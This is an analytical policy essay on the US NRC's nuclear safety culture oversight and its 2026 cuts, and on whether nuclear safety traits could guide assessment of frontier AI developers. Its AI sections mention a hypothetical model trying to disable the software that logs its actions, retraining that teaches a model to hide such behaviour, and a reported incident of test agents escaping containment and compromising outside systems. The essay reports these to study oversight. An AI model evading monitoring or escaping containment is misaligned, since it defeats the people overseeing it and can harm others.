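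Better training might help. Ordinary inspectors' training on culture consisted of one self-study exercise, a computer course and some discussion in other classes. Inspectors who had also qualified as safety culture assessors told the 2023 reviewers that the additional training helped them recognize problems earlier. They may be right, but people who have completed a long course tend to think it was worthwhile.

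### Whether the warnings came in time

The NRC's warnings have been least successful at getting companies to act early. The 2023 reviewers considered the program only partially effective for plants in Columns 1 and 2, where early action would do the most good. They concluded that the program's failure to prompt such action had contributed to the plant's decline in every Column 4 case they reviewed. The review completed in 2020 had already raised concerns that the 2015 changes made the program less responsive to signs of trouble. NRC managers adopted two of that review's recommendations that required fewer resources: to explain cultural concerns more fully in letters to licensees, and not to close an issue merely because the number of findings had fallen.

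Sometimes the NRC saw that a company's culture was weak and said so, but the company didn't change. Before Browns Ferry reached Column 4, the NRC had raised long-standing substantive issues there and used every option the program gave it, but its later review found that none of this had produced a lasting improvement. A more accurate way to detect weak culture would have made little difference there, because the NRC already knew about the problem.

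Early action has worked in narrower cases. At one plant, the NRC asked the licensee to investigate whether staff in the radiation protection department were afraid to speak up. The licensee found that they were and took corrective action, and a follow-up inspection found that they were no longer afraid. The department's performance had not yet declined, and nobody can say whether it would have. But the problem was specific, the people affected could describe it, and the licensee could tell when it was over.

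The formal process is too slow to use its best evidence. The 2023 figures show that a plant is at greater risk of decline in the year after it accumulates many findings, but under the 2015 rule a cross-cutting issue can open only at the end of that year. *Dispositioning of Safety Culture Program Effectiveness Review Recommendations* (Felts, 2023) proposed a quicker and cheaper step, in which NRC managers would talk to a licensee about any cultural concerns that came up in their quarterly reviews of its plant.

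## Industry objections and the NRC's changes of 2026

In October 2024 the NRC slightly expanded its work on safety culture by adding guidance on such conversations to its assessment manual. In 2026 the Commission made much larger cuts to its oversight. It dropped the 23 cross-cutting aspects, stopped combining White ratings to trigger a deeper review, and reduced routine inspection by more than a third. The industry had wanted lighter oversight for years, although the culture program was not its first target.

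### The case against the program

The industry's most basic argument is that operators are responsible for their own culture and already monitor it. Under NEI 09-07, a guideline from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a panel at each plant regularly reviews corrective action records, inspection results, employees' concerns and similar evidence for signs of a weakening culture, and reports to the site's senior managers. INPO also evaluates the plants. On this view, NRC inspectors who count cross-cutting aspects repeat work that people inside the plant do better. Some people the NRC's staff consulted for their 2025 paper on the Reactor Oversight Process wanted to abolish the count for this reason.

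The industry also objects to the effort involved. Inspectors could spend a long time choosing one aspect for a Green finding that hardly mattered. They needed their colleagues' agreement and sometimes had to discuss the choice with the licensee. More serious ratings cost much more. In *Proposed SECY on ROP Enhancement*, a letter from NEI to the NRC, Uhle (2019) cited a power company executive who estimated that preparing for and completing a typical inspection after a White rating cost about $1 million. The executive added that managers would do better to spend the time on safety.

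Uhle argued that the plants no longer needed so much attention. NEI calculated that the average risk of core damage had fallen to about a fifth of its level in 2000, when the oversight process began. In May 2019, 92 of the 98 operating reactors were in Column 1 of the Action Matrix, and 99.9 percent of the performance statistics they reported were Green.

The complaint about effort and subjectivity is the industry's strongest, and NRC staff largely accepted it. The argument that licensees can monitor themselves is weaker. A panel at Davis-Besse might well have shared its managers' complacency. Similarly, an NRC official said in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) that licensees often assess themselves before engineering inspections, and inspectors still find problems the licensees missed. NRC staff also worried in 2025 that licensees would track cultural causes less rigorously if the agency stopped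 doing so. The Green statistics may mean that the plants are excellent, but because almost every plant gets the top mark, they cannot show which plants are getting worse.

### What NEI asked for in 2018 and 2019

In January 2018 the head of the NRC's staff asked for ideas on "transformational" changes to regulation, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Staff Recommends Scaling Back Reactor Inspections*. NEI sent 27 recommendations that September. Its slides for a meeting the next day, *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement* (2018), grouped its proposals under four headings: routine inspections, the Action Matrix, the method for rating findings, and the response to problems that inspectors find. Cross-cutting issues did not have a heading.

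Uhle's May 2019 letter was mainly about White ratings. NEI wanted the NRC to stop issuing press releases about White findings, to call their significance "low" instead of "low to moderate", and to match follow-up inspections to the seriousness of the problem. These requests still mattered for the oversight of culture, because enough White ratings could trigger a culture review. NEI had less reason to object to the cross-cutting program, which was producing very few issues.

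In June 2019 the NRC staff sent the commissioners SECY-19-0067, *Recommendations for Enhancing the Reactor Oversight Process* (2019), which proposed shorter, narrower and less frequent inspections in some areas. Its contents list shows nine enclosures, none of them on cross-cutting issues. The NRC's *Reactor Oversight Process Enhancement Initiative* (2019), a notice inviting public comment, listed that subject among possible long-term changes.

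Members of Congress disagreed about the paper. House Democrats warned that "cutting corners" could eventually lead to a disaster, according to Power Technology. The NRC's reply to Senator John Barrasso, who chaired the Senate's environment committee, records that he urged the commissioners in March 2020 to act on the staff's proposals. The NRC received 89 public comments, only four of them from the industry. The commissioners never decided on the paper. In August 2021 they let the staff withdraw it because, as Vietti-Cook recorded, the staff had not considered some relevant new information.

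Parts of the paper returned later, and NEI got only some of what it wanted. In 2023 the Commission agreed that a White finding should stop counting as soon as the licensee passed the follow-up inspection, which NEI had supported. But it applied the same rule to White performance statistics. NEI had opposed this because those statistics would otherwise stop counting once the numbers improved. In March 2023 the Commission also refused to change team reviews of plants' corrective action programs from every two years to every three.

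### What happened to the proposals of 2023

That same month, the NRC's reviewers published their study of the safety culture program and proposed ways to examine culture before a plant was in serious trouble. NEI sent written comments on May 9 and the power company Florida Power & Light on June 29, according to slides by Felts, who headed the NRC division responsible for reactor oversight. In September, Felts set out what managers would do with each proposal.

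| Proposal | Managers' decision |
|---|---|
| Let the NRC evaluate culture independently at plants in Column 2 | Dropped |
| Assess culture at every plant every two or three years | Dropped |
| Extend procedure 93100, on fear of speaking up, to all of safety culture | Accepted, for use when another inspection reveals a problem |
| Train inspectors better | Accepted |
| Discuss cultural concerns with licensees after quarterly reviews | Accepted |

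Felts rejected independent evaluations in Column 2 because inspectors there already checked that the licensee had considered culture in its own analysis. If inspectors thought the licensee was not correcting a cultural problem, they could ask a senior regional official to approve a follow-up. This arrangement works when someone has noticed the problem, but it is less likely to reveal weaknesses the licensee has overlooked, which the independent evaluations were meant to find.

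Saving inspection time was a poor reason to drop the regular assessments. The reviewers estimated that each would take 60 to 80 inspection hours. Routine inspection of a typical two-reactor site took about 2,000 hours a year. The estimate looks low for a team of four or five people spending a week at the plant, but even five people working 40 hours each, once every three years, would add only about 3 percent to the annual total. Felts relied instead on the Commission's earlier decision, as some commenters had, and did not propose asking the Commission to reconsider.

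Managers had hoped to finish the changes by the end of 2023, but the quarterly discussions took until October 2024. The NRC did not add guidance on using procedure 93100 to the Column 2 inspection procedure until May 2026 (*Change Notice 26-022*, 2026). By then, the Commission had approved a much larger revision of the oversight process.

### Three options for the cross-cutting program

Pressure for that revision came from outside the NRC. In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which required the agency to report on how it could make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 an executive order from President Trump told the NRC to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to "reduce unnecessary burdens". NEI's *Accelerating NRC Reform* (2025) listed reform of the process among the industry's highest-level requests.

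In June 2025 the NRC's staff gave the commissioners three options for cross-cutting issues, in a paper known as SECY-25-0045:

| Option | Main argument for it | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Keep the program as it was | Inspectors and licensees understood it | Choosing among 23 aspects was subjective and took too much effort |
| 2. Label findings only by area | Inspectors would choose among three labels | Licensees would get a less specific idea of what to fix |
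| 3. End the program | The NRC would spend less on minor findings | The oversight process would lose its only means of tracking culture |

The staff recommended option 2. They had also considered labeling findings with the ten traits of the common language, but expected this to save almost no effort. They rejected a system in which licensees would track the aspects and the NRC would check their work, because this would shift the burden to licensees and still require the NRC to develop a way to check that work.

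One of the staff's arguments for option 2 was unsound. The staff took counts by area to be a stronger indicator of cultural problems because plants had reached the thresholds for an area twice as often as those for a single aspect, but that frequency depends mostly on where the NRC sets the thresholds. A better argument available to the staff was that the reviewers of 2023 had linked counts by area to later decline, so the NRC could drop the aspects and keep the measure with the best evidence behind it.

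### How the commissioners voted

Wright, who was then chairman, voted against the staff's option in a written vote, *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (Wright, 2025). He thought the program was still too subjective, but did not want to lose the only part of the oversight process that captured anything about culture. He wrote that the staff should "explore objective ways to evaluate safety culture" and return with a paper for the commissioners to vote on.

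In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell also voted against it because the program gave early signs of declining performance. Crowell wanted the staff to work out suitable thresholds, with the common language in mind, before simplifying anything. In *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, Marzano supported the move to areas but also asked the staff to reconsider the thresholds or find a more objective way to identify a theme, and warned that complacency could undo the industry's progress.

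Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, supported the option but cautioned against the search that Wright wanted. Nieh wrote that the NRC had limited resources in behavioral science, organizational development and safety culture, and that it didn't need such an effort without some sign of a problem. In his view, resident inspectors, the culture reviews at troubled plants and the industry's own organizations gave the agency enough information. Nieh headed the NRC office to which Uhle addressed NEI's letter in 2019, and he became chairman shortly after this vote.

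Nieh's concern about resources was reasonable. An agency with few specialists could easily produce a measure that looked objective but meant little. The 2004 commissioners had also asked for more objective findings about culture, and 20 years later Wright still found the program too subjective. But waiting for signs of a problem works only if the existing program would reveal them, and this was one of the things Wright and Crowell doubted.

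The Commission, which by then had five members, approved option 2 on January 26, 2026. It told the staff to reconsider the thresholds for a theme "or another objective means" of identifying one, but left out Wright's broader search for ways to evaluate culture. It also adopted, almost word for word, Crowell's demand that the staff use data to justify any reduction in inspections.

The same decision changed the Action Matrix. A plant can no longer reach Column 3 by accumulating White ratings, and a White finding that the licensee identified itself no longer counts toward the plant's column. The staff acknowledged that inspectors would therefore not make their independent check of culture at a plant with several White ratings, and suggested using procedure 93100 instead. No plant had reached Column 3 through White ratings since 2015, which the staff saw as evidence that the old rule was unnecessary.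 Crowell opposed the change and replied that this might equally mean the rule was working. Marzano thought the decision premature, because excluding the findings that licensees identified would already reduce the number of White ratings.

### The 38 percent cut in inspections

Two weeks later the staff proposed to reduce routine inspection. King (2026), in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, estimated that the changes, together with those already approved and others planned for security, would cut direct inspection hours by 38 percent. Routine inspection had taken about 2,165 hours a year at each site in 2000 and still took 2,012 at a typical site with two reactors. A 38 percent cut from 2,012 hours would leave about 1,250.

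King, who headed the NRC's staff, justified the cut mainly by the industry's improved record:

- Events that significantly raised the risk of core damage had fallen by about 60 percent in 25 years.
- Since 2020, reactors had shut down suddenly about half as often as in the first five years of the oversight process.
- Findings rated worse than Green had averaged about 70 percent fewer a year since 2015 than before.
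- Performance statistics rated worse than Green had fallen by 86 percent over the same periods.

The first two figures are the most persuasive because they depend little on what inspectors choose to write down. They show that the plants became safer, but not that their culture improved. King attributed much of the fall in serious findings to modifications that made equipment failures less dangerous, and part of it to new rating criteria for security. The plants also improved while the NRC was inspecting them almost as much as in 2000. King acknowledged that nobody could calculate exactly how many inspection hours the agency needed.

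The NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, a fact sheet for the public, gave as a further reason that some inspections took a lot of time and produced very few findings. Those inspections may have been unnecessary, or licensees may have behaved well because they expected to be inspected. The NRC could have tested this by reducing inspections at some plants first and comparing the results.

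Some resistance came from inside the agency. Crowell had already written that the review could not consist solely of cutting inspections. The staff's paper also mentions a formal internal objection to new criteria for deciding which problems are too minor to document. The agency kept the objection and its own response confidential.

The Commission approved the cuts on March 25, 2026. In the same memorandum, it removed two people from the team that inspects corrective action programs, narrowed the inspection's scope and made it triennial, a change it had refused three years earlier. This matters for culture because the staff and Nieh had both described inspections of how plants find and fix problems as a safeguard. In December, Nieh had cited them as another layer of protection against declining performance.

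### The thresholds since then

The NRC put the new rules into its manual on May 14, 2026. The thresholds for whole areas, such as 20 human performance findings in 12 months, are the same as in 2015. The staff removed the threshold for a single aspect, which had accounted for a third of the cases in their 2025 paper, so the program is now less sensitive.

The hypothetical plant South received six "conservative bias" findings in one 12-month period, enough for a theme under the 2015 rule. It has no theme under the 2026 rule, which requires 20 human performance findings in all, because it had only 17. Previously, six "conservative bias" findings at three assessments in a row would have led to a cross-cutting issue. Now South would have nothing on its record even then, unless its total reached 20.

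That total will be harder to reach because inspectors will document fewer Green findings under the new criteria for minor problems. If a site's work deteriorated and its human performance findings rose from their normal four a year to 12, it would still be eight short of a theme. The staff could restore some sensitivity by basing the thresholds on recent numbers of findings, or by looking for plants whose own numbers have risen sharply. The Commission's instruction to reconsider the thresholds allows either, but the manual issued in May contains neither change.

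An inspection at Holtec's Palisades plant shows how the new labels work. *Palisades Nuclear Plant* (Ziolkowski, 2026) reported that workers entered a fuel-handling pit in February although nobody had surveyed its floor for contamination. A later survey found contamination at 13 times the level at which work was supposed to stop. Radioactivity in the air also repeatedly exceeded the stop-work limit, and on several occasions staff did not tell the required managers or record the problem. No worker exceeded the legal dose limit, and the finding was Green.

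The inspectors assigned it to problem identification and resolution. Under the old system they would have had to choose a narrower cause, such as "identification" or "resolution". The change makes little difference to Palisades' managers, because the report describes in detail what went wrong, but the NRC can no longer easily search its records for plants where the same narrow cause keeps recurring. The choice of area can still be disputed. Workers had failed to follow procedures, so the inspectors could have called it a human performance problem, and the cover letter includes instructions for contesting their choice.

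The list of aspects still exists, and the manual allows inspectors to consult it when they choose an area. The NRC had not revised it since 2019, according to the agency's August 2026 contents list.

### Why the program was easy to shrink

The Commission had created the safety culture program by instructing its staff, and it could shrink the program the same way, without changing a regulation. Its 2004 instructions had also kept the program from growing in 2023.

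The part of the program that covers raising concerns fared better. It has the most legal support, since retaliation is illegal. In 2026 the NRC kept its separate rule for themes about raising concerns, and it still sends chilling effect letters, including one to Holtec that October. The law may not be the only reason, because frightened workers are also easier to identify than complacent managers.

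A shortage of expertise made the program harder to defend. Most inspectors had little training on culture, which made it easier for licensees to dismiss the inspectors' choices as subjective. When Wright proposed looking for something better, Nieh could point to the agency's lack of specialists. The Dutch central bank, by contrast, hired psychologists when it began to examine boards. If a regulator starts without such people, the weakness of its early judgments may become the argument against hiring them.

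The program also had few enthusiastic supporters. Some licensees found it a burden, some inspectors doubted its value, and even Wright, who wanted to preserve it, thought it needed more work. The best evidence that it could predict decline appeared only in 2023. Good safety records weakened its support further because they made it look unnecessary, and nobody could prove the program had contributed to them.

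The Commission has ordered a review of the combined effects of its changes, with a target date of December 2028, and has told the staff they may increase inspections again if safety performance declines significantly. Safety culture may weaken well before performance does. To detect that, the reviewers would need to know what the culture was like at the plants before the cuts took effect, but the NRC has no plan to assess culture at plants that are performing well.

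## Which nuclear safety traits apply to AI developers

Nuclear inspectors judge safety culture against a large body of agreed technical requirements. Every plant has a design basis (the set of accidents it must withstand) and procedures that operators have tested for decades. Under the NRC's *Inspection Manual*, assessors at a plant in serious trouble select requirements related to each safety culture trait, look for cases where the plant did not meet them, and ask whether a weak trait contributed. Frontier AI developers have few such agreed requirements. An assessor could apply some of the ten nuclear traits to them almost unchanged, but others hardly at all.

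### The missing-practice problem

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a model on Thursday. On Monday, a tester reports that in four of 200 trial runs the model tried to switch off the software that records its actions, and nobody knows why. The manager asks whether the tester can support a release on Thursday, and the tester says yes.

The manager of the hypothetical plant South asked an engineer the same question about a vibrating pump. But engineers elsewhere had run many similar pumps and would agree that growing vibration often means wear. An assessor could therefore fault South's manager for not asking about the cause, even though the pump was within its limit. No comparable limit exists for how often a model may try to escape monitoring, and specialists disagree about what such behavior in a test predicts. The decision whether to release the model may not show how careful a manager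 is, because a careful manager might release it after hard thought and a careless one might hold it back only for fear of bad publicity.

According to the essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, before engineers trust a device that has to work the first time, they need to know exactly what it should do in every situation that matters and what conditions it will meet. They also need to predict its performance from the properties of its parts and check those predictions against tests. A bridge designer can do all this, but the essay argues that nobody could specify exactly what an AI that founds and runs a company should do, because much of its value would come from doing things that nobody had thought of.

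The essay was a response to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" and wanted hundreds of pages of specifications. Its author agrees that AI needs equally rigorous methods but doesn't know what they would be. One reader replied that engineers could at least make AI very reliable at narrow tasks. The author answered that a car proven on a dry indoor track may still fail at high speed in cold rain. Both points matter to an assessor, because some narrow tasks at an AI developer have good established methods, but a company that follows them all may still release a dangerous model.

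Established industries also have records to learn from. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, comes from MIRI, a research institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. The engineer writes that safety engineers usually have years or decades of data and detailed causal models, while frontier AI developers have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. AI developers have no customary limit on the risk they accept, whereas in oil and gas, according to the engineer, companies routinely accept at most very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death a year from a single source.

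*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) points out that when an industry has no mature standard, its common practice becomes the baseline. An assessor who compared AI developers only with one another would therefore approve of a careless company if its rivals were equally careless.

### Sorting the ten traits

The table sorts the traits in the common language of 2014 by how much technical agreement an assessor would need to apply them.

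| Trait | Agreement needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Environment for raising concerns | Little | Retaliation is wrong even if the concern was mistaken |
| Leadership safety values and actions | Little | Assessors can see what leaders reward and whom they listen to |
| Respectful work environment | Little | Bullying looks much the same in any industry |
| Effective safety communication | Little | Leaders can explain a decision whether or not it was right |
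| Personal accountability | Some | People can take charge of a task, but may not know what standard to meet |
| Problem identification and resolution | Some | Staff can record a problem without being able to tell whether they have fixed it |
| Continuous learning | Some | Severe incidents are few, and competitors guard information |
| Questioning attitude | Some | Models surprise their developers too often for work to stop every time |
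| Decision making | Some | Experts have not agreed what counts as safe enough to proceed |
| Work processes | A great deal | The trait presupposes proven procedures and known design margins |

The traits in the first group concern how people treat one another, so an assessor can judge them without knowing whether the model is dangerous. If the manager took the tester off the project for reporting the four runs, that would be retaliation even if the model's behavior was a quirk of the test. Leaders' conduct is nearly as easy to judge. The NRC expects rewards and sanctions to favor safety, so an assessor could ask whether the manager's bonus depends on the release date. But the leadership trait also includes having enough staff to do the work safely, which is harder to judge because nobody knows how many testers a new model needs.

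Problem resolution needs adapting because a retrained model can pass a retest without being fixed. Suppose the developer retrains the model until it leaves the recording software alone, then sees no attempts in 200 new runs. At a nuclear plant, a clean retest would normally be good evidence that a repair had worked. But training a model to pass a test for bad behavior can also train it to conceal that behavior. The engineer writing for MIRI distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare tire. Retraining can turn an evident failure into a hidden one. An assessor should therefore ask whether staff looked for the cause and whether they checked the fix with tests not used in the retraining.

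The decision-making trait calls on managers to establish that an action is safe before they proceed. Even 200 test runs in which the model never tries to switch off the software may not establish this. A model that tries in 1.5 percent of runs would have about a 5 percent chance of making no attempts in 200 runs, but would make about 15,000 attempts over a million uses. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what the attempts could lead to, which may be in dispute. An assessor can still ask whether the company chose its threshold before it saw the results, and whether it gave reasons. Barkett and colleagues add that each new generation of models needs its own evidence of safety, because releasing an earlier model without incident proves little about a more capable one.

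A questioning attitude also has to be applied more loosely to AI developers. Nuclear workers are supposed to stop when conditions are uncertain, but an AI research team that stopped at every unexpected result would get little done. The team would have to decide in advance which unexpected results should stop work.

Of the nuclear safety traits, work processes applies least well to AI developers. The NRC expects plants to keep equipment within its design margins and staff to follow procedures. A developer training a new kind of model may not know the model's margins, and last year's procedure may be wrong for it. An assessor who criticized staff for departing from that procedure could encourage worse practice.

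Record-keeping, computer security and the isolation of test systems are among the exceptions. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which AI agents under evaluation exploited a chain of software flaws to escape containment and compromised another company's live systems. A developer can write a procedure for isolating its tests, and an assessor can check that staff follow it, even if nobody knows why an agent tries to escape.

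### Why a safety culture may be hard to build

David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, argues that most other safety measures depend on culture. Audits and standards help a company do better if its people care about safety. Otherwise, they become box-ticking, or the company cheats, as carmakers did on emissions tests.

But Manheim expects AI developers to find such a culture hard to build, for several reasons:

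- A safety culture usually requires agreement about the risks, which the AI field lacks.
- People are more careful when a danger is always present or could hurt them personally. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on others.
- Most safety cultures rely on routines, such as checklists and drills, that deal with current risks. Few AI risks lend themselves to these.
- AI companies inherited their habits from academia, where few researchers consider the risks of their work, and from startups, which prize speed.
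- They don't put safety ahead of profit, and they aren't hiring people who care about safety culture.

Delay also makes the task harder, because cultures are hard to change once they have formed. Manheim suggests that developers use risk analysis, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) to serve some of the purposes that routines serve elsewhere. He thinks audits are most useful once a company already prioritizes safety, but in the near term they could at least make it widely known when a company does not.

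The first obstacle is the most serious for an assessor, because it is the missing-practice problem in another form. The contrast with other industries makes them look better than they are. Manheim writes that at nuclear plants and airlines everything stops when there is a safety problem, but Davis-Besse kept running while acid ate through its reactor lid. Personal danger and routines may not be enough to keep people careful either. In a comment on *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard*, an essay about AI companies, a reader described a laboratory where his wife had worked with the COVID virus. The staff wore pressurized suits and had passed an exam after about a month of safety training, yet they put off replacing filters and worked all night without proper sleep. The anecdote is secondhand, but accident investigations have found the same pattern of people relaxing because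 nothing bad had happened.

### What high-reliability organizations offer

In 1984, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers responded by studying organizations that run dangerous technology and seldom have accidents, including nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the power grid. They called them high-reliability organizations. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applied their findings to AI. Such organizations have five habits:

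- They study every failure and near miss, and take a lack of failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They seek several explanations of an event from people with different expertise.
- They always have a small group of people who understand what the system is doing.
- They practice dealing with surprises.
- They let anyone raise an alarm and halt operations.

These habits suit AI developers because they don't require a complete list of hazards. An assessor could ask whether the tester who saw the four runs had the authority to stop the release. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the first habit to propose how researchers could show that a danger is absent, not just unseen.

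Dietterich also concluded that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability. In 15 trials of face recognition, police in South Wales caught 234 wanted people but had 2,451 false alarms. Careful staff could check every alarm at a public event, but an officer with a body camera who faces an armed suspect could not. Under this rule, a developer too rushed to investigate its test results should not release the model.

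The main objection is that high-reliability organizations and AI developers learn under different conditions. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) lists "a limited degree of trial-and-error learning" among the traits of high-reliability organizations, whereas AI developers improve their models largely by trial and error. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* notes that nuclear plants and aircraft carriers do roughly the same thing repeatedly and soon find out when they make a mistake. Its author thought that designing new aircraft might be a closer parallel to AI research, but didn't know where to find out how designers did it.

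The essay also cites a hospital program based on the same principles, after which serious safety events reportedly fell to zero over nine years. But the hospital relied on staff to report events, and it counted one only if someone had departed from "the standard of care", so the result depended on an agreed standard of practice.

### Did early nuclear power have the same problem?

Nuclear power and aviation were once new too, and they built their safety cultures while still learning which practices were safe. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) found that industry consortia had been key to improving safety in both. American nuclear operators founded INPO before they fully understood how plants fail.

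The dates only partly support this comparison. British regulators and operators had technical methods long before anyone spoke of safety culture. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case, a structured argument that a plant is safe, in 1965. The term "safety culture" appeared 21 years later, after Chernobyl. The NRC also took its main steps on culture in response to incidents. If AI developers repeat this pattern, they will build their safety cultures after serious accidents.

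The US Navy's nuclear program under Admiral Hyman Rickover may be a better example, because it trained very young crews to run reactors safely when the technology was new. But those crews could measure radiation and temperature directly, while AI developers have no equivalent instrument for a model's intentions.

A precedent from software is more helpful. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that AI is not too novel for traditional safety methods, and points to site reliability engineering, the discipline that large technology companies use to keep their services running. Its central tool is the error budget. If a company promises that a service will work 99.9 percent of the time, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the service exceeds this allowance, engineers can delay new features until it is reliable again. Executives can usually overrule them, but doing so is deliberately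 difficult and requires a written review.

This method works because leaders agree to the limit before they know which product it will delay. An AI developer could do the same with its safety tests. But outages are obvious within minutes and usually do limited harm, so a company can learn from many of them. According to the paper, site reliability engineers accept some failures, while safety engineers try to avoid certain losses altogether.

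*Unsafe at any AUC* also warns companies that they can't install culture like an operating system, a comparison from the sociologist Susan Silbey. Whether an employee's objection stops anything depends on whether leaders have already agreed to accept the loss from stopping. The paper cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues saw the role as a formality. A developer that copied all five high-reliability habits into its handbook might also see little effect.

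### Talk without safety

The traits that apply most easily to AI developers are also among the easiest to fake. Executives can praise openness, hold safety meetings and thank people for their concerns without changing any release. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this "safetywashing" and gives the example of an organization that publicizes its dedication to safety while very few of its researchers do work that improves it. An assessor who lacks a technical standard may rely heavily on such displays and end up favoring the company that is best at presenting itself as safe.

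*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a scale of safety cultures that runs from "pathological", marked by blame and denial, through "bureaucratic" to "generative". A company with excellent paperwork and no curiosity about hidden faults belongs around the middle. To distinguish such a company from a generative one, assessors should give more weight to decisions in which the company gave something up, such as delaying a release or canceling a feature, than to paperwork. This evidence is also imperfect, because a company may delay a model for commercial reasons and call it caution.

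### A company's own promises as the standard

Many developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. An assessor could compare a company's conduct with its own framework, and the company would have little basis to object to a standard it had set itself. For example, if a company had promised to investigate any attempt by a model to evade monitoring, releasing a model after such an attempt without investigating would be a clear failure.

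AI developers' written promises are often too limited to judge their safety culture by. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of 12 companies, and eight scored 10 percent or lower on risk culture. xAI scored 50 percent, partly for saying it might survey employees about future developments in AI. These grades measure what companies wrote, so a company's culture could be better or worse than its score suggests.

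Judging companies only by whether they keep their promises would also favor those that promise little. A developer with strict commitments might break one in a difficult case and look worse than a rival that had made none. Barkett and colleagues compare AI developers' frameworks to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, in which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the aviation regulator was supposed to oversee. AI developers likewise define, carry out and enforce their own frameworks. A company can follow such a framework fully while its idea of acceptable risk gradually changes.

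The ONR holds licensees to arrangements for organizational change that they have written themselves, which suggests a partial solution. An outside body could set minimum contents for AI developers' frameworks and then hold each company to what it had written. It should also examine revisions, because if a company weakens a commitment shortly before that commitment would have delayed a release, the change is evidence of its priorities.

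A useful minimum would be an estimate of residual risk, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions. As of December 2025, the engineer writing for MIRI knew of no major AI developer that had published one. Such an estimate might well be wrong, but it would let assessors compare a company's decisions with its written account of how much risk it accepted and why.

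## What a regulator could observe at an AI developer

An estimate of residual risk could show a regulator how much danger an AI developer says it accepts. To learn how much weight the developer's people give safety in practice, the regulator would need evidence of what they did when safety conflicted with meeting a launch date or keeping up with a rival. The table lists eight kinds of such evidence. Most of it is internal, so the regulator would need legal power to obtain it.

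| Evidence | What it may show | How a company could game it | What to check it against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departures from the company's safety framework | Whether commitments hold when they cost something | Write vague commitments, or weaken them before a release | Earlier versions, and managers' recorded reasons for each change |
| Releases delayed or stopped | Whether safety evidence can change a decision | Describe a commercial delay as caution | Messages and minutes from before the decision |
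| Time allowed for testing | Whether managers leave room for bad results | Count days when testers lacked the final model | Test logs, and planned tests that staff dropped |
| Near misses and repeat problems | Whether staff report problems and managers fix the causes | Discourage reports, or file a repeat under a new name | An outside search of the raw records |
| Concerns raised and how they ended | Whether speaking up achieves anything | Close cases quickly, or handle them in unrecorded conversations | Interviews with the people who raised them |
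| Retaliation claims | Whether speaking up is dangerous | Settle claims confidentially | Pay, ratings and assignments before and after each concern |
| Safety staff's authority and turnover | Whether safety staff can influence decisions | Give someone a senior title but no power | Decisions that safety staff opposed, and departures from other teams |
| Executive pay terms | What the board rewards | Add a safety bonus that everyone always receives | Payouts after incidents, and the value of executives' shares |

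### Promises, delays and testing time

Outsiders can often see that a company has departed from its safety promises, but they can seldom see why. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this violated commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit. Google published a report weeks later, which an AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google may have finished its safety tests before the release and only published the report late, or it may have released the model before knowing the results. An inspector could find out which by comparing the dates in the test logs with the release date.

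An omission from a public document is weaker evidence. In late 2026, Cheng (2026) pointed out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Anthropic's public roadmap of high-priority safety goals had no goal for alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. Anthropic was doing a good deal of alignment work at the time, so the omission doesn't show that the company was indifferent, though it leaves outsiders without a target to hold the company to.

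Developers sometimes delay a release because someone else asked them to, even if the delay looks like a sacrifice for safety. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government wanted to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models over their hacking abilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Neither case reveals much about the developer's own priorities. An assessor should look for delays that employees proposed, including those that managers refused. The refusals matter because a company that agreed to one of ten proposed delays may have a different culture from a company that agreed to the only one proposed.

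Testing time is also hard to interpret. A company that gives its testers 12 days instead of 30 may be rushing them, or it may have automated much of their work. Extra days help little if no test for the problem exists. Cheng noted that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet. An assessor should therefore ask whether staff completed the tests they had planned and, if not, who decided to drop the rest.

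Outside testers could confirm part of the answer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, asked why Google had not named the institutions that tested one of its models. He argued that if the testers were known, they could confirm the basic facts on the day of release, even if their full reports took longer. A regulator could also ask them how many days they had to test the model and whether they had the final version.

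### Staff, complaints and pay

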